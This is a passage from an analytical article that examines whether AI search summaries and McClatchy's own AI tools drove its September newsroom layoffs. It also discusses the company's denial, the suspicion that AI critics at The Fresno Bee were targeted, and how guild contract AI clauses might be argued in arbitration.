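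In June, Google said it would let some website owners in the United Kingdom opt out of the summaries. If enough publishers do so while staying in ordinary search results, researchers could compare the change in their traffic with the change for publishers who did not opt out. That would isolate the summaries' effect much better than a chain-wide total can.

Lost traffic can help explain the layoffs only if it also reduced revenue. AI summaries arrived too late to explain the first years of the 41 percent fall in consumer revenue cited in Greg Farmer's memo. The $34 million drop is easier to connect to AI search because it covers a single recent year and includes advertising, which depends on visits. But it also includes print, whose revenue was shrinking before people used chatbots, and executives are not known to have told staff how much of the loss came from websites.

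Part of the 17 percent fall in digital subscribers may be a result of the layoffs. In May, executives said the decline had just begun. If so, most of it happened over the next six months, and some of it came after September 10, when readers in several cities were angry about the layoffs. Monthly figures would show whether cancellations jumped in September.

Even with those gaps, AI search very probably contributed to the layoffs by leaving McClatchy with less money. That does not show whether the company's own AI tools can do a reporter's job.

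### The company's denial

The clearest denial that AI was behind the layoffs came from an anonymous person close to the executive decision-making. On the day of the layoffs, this person told The New York Times that they were instead about "business performance in some areas," as Keierleber recounts. The person was evidently in a position to know, but also had a reason to deny AI's role. Several of the guilds' contracts restrict replacing staff with AI, and a union lawyer could use a statement that the company had done so.

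The insider's denial is consistent with much of the other evidence. In the memo, Farmer attributed the cuts to subscriber revenue, and the cuts were much deeper at some papers than others, as might happen if managers were responding to local results. McClatchy has not published results by paper, so outsiders can't check whether the weakest papers lost the most people. "Business performance" could also include the damage from AI search, so the insider's statement is compatible with Hunter's account of why money was short, even though it contradicts the claim that AI took over the work.

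McClatchy said it had 35 more reporter positions across its brands than a year earlier, according to What's New in Publishing's account of the spring town hall. Positions can be vacant, and "brands" may include more than newspapers. But if the number is roughly right, the company was adding reporting jobs in the same months it introduced the CSA, which is hard to reconcile with a plan at that time to replace reporters. The September layoffs then removed more than twice that many jobs. Either the company's plans changed between spring and September, or executives had hidden their intentions. The worsening audience figures make a change of plans plausible.

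Hunter also told staff in November that trusted local brands were still an advantage and that the market would keep rewarding credible content. For that to be true, the company has to keep some reporting, if only to supply the stories its tools rewrite.

### The suggestion about Fresno

An unproven, secondhand suggestion has circulated that McClatchy singled out critics of AI in its layoffs at The Fresno Bee. Journalists had some reason to be suspicious, because the company had written AI use into job descriptions and performance reviews, and Straight Arrow interpreted the May town hall as a threat of consequences for anyone who refused to use AI.

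However, opposition to the tool was so common that almost any round of layoffs would have included critics. In Sacramento, 31 of the guild's 35 members signed the letter withholding their bylines, so dismissing ten of the 35 at random would have removed about nine signers. There is also no pattern among the chain's best-known critics, since Bryan Clark in Boise lost his job while Lange and Sherred kept theirs. Showing that McClatchy targeted critics would require either evidence that critics in Fresno were laid off at a clearly higher rate than colleagues with similar jobs, or a message from a manager showing that intent. Federal labor law prohibits punishing employees for acting together over working conditions, so the guild could take legal action if it had such evidence.

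### The AI clauses since September

No guild is known to have invoked its AI clause over the September layoffs. The grievances filed in April were about the CSA's introduction, mostly the lack of notice, and came before anyone lost a job. Clark promised to go to arbitration quickly if AI took over guild work in Idaho, but the laid-off staff there did not leave until October 11, so the guild has had little time to see what happened to their work.

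The Washington and Idaho contract forbids replacing guild members with AI, so an arbitrator in Boise or Tacoma would mainly have to compare the work done before and after the layoffs. The guild would need to show that AI was now doing a particular task that a laid-off member had regularly done. Managers' motives would matter less. Much of the evidence would come from published articles, including their credits and disclaimers, and the guild could ask the company for records from the CSA.

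Sacramento's guild would have a harder case to prove, because its contract bars only layoffs that result "directly" from AI. An arbitrator would have to find that the technology itself led managers to eliminate the jobs. The company would likely cite Farmer's memo in its defense. Dorsey's remark about automating core functions would help the guild somewhat, but he made it two months later about a future plan. A planning document from before September 10 that matched specific jobs to AI tools would be far stronger evidence.

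The contracts may not address whether their protection extends beyond the newspapers' own sites to the new websites. In a hypothetical case, one of the Washington papers lays off the reporter who covers a university team, and Student Section publishes AI-written articles about that team. McClatchy could argue that work for a national website had never belonged to that paper's guild. The guild could answer that the articles covered the same team for many of the same readers, and an arbitrator would have to settle the dispute.

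A complaint about notice might be easier to bring. The April grievances rely on clauses that require notice of major technological change, and putting AI agents into employees' daily work would seem to qualify. McClatchy could reply that the November 6 town hall served as notice.
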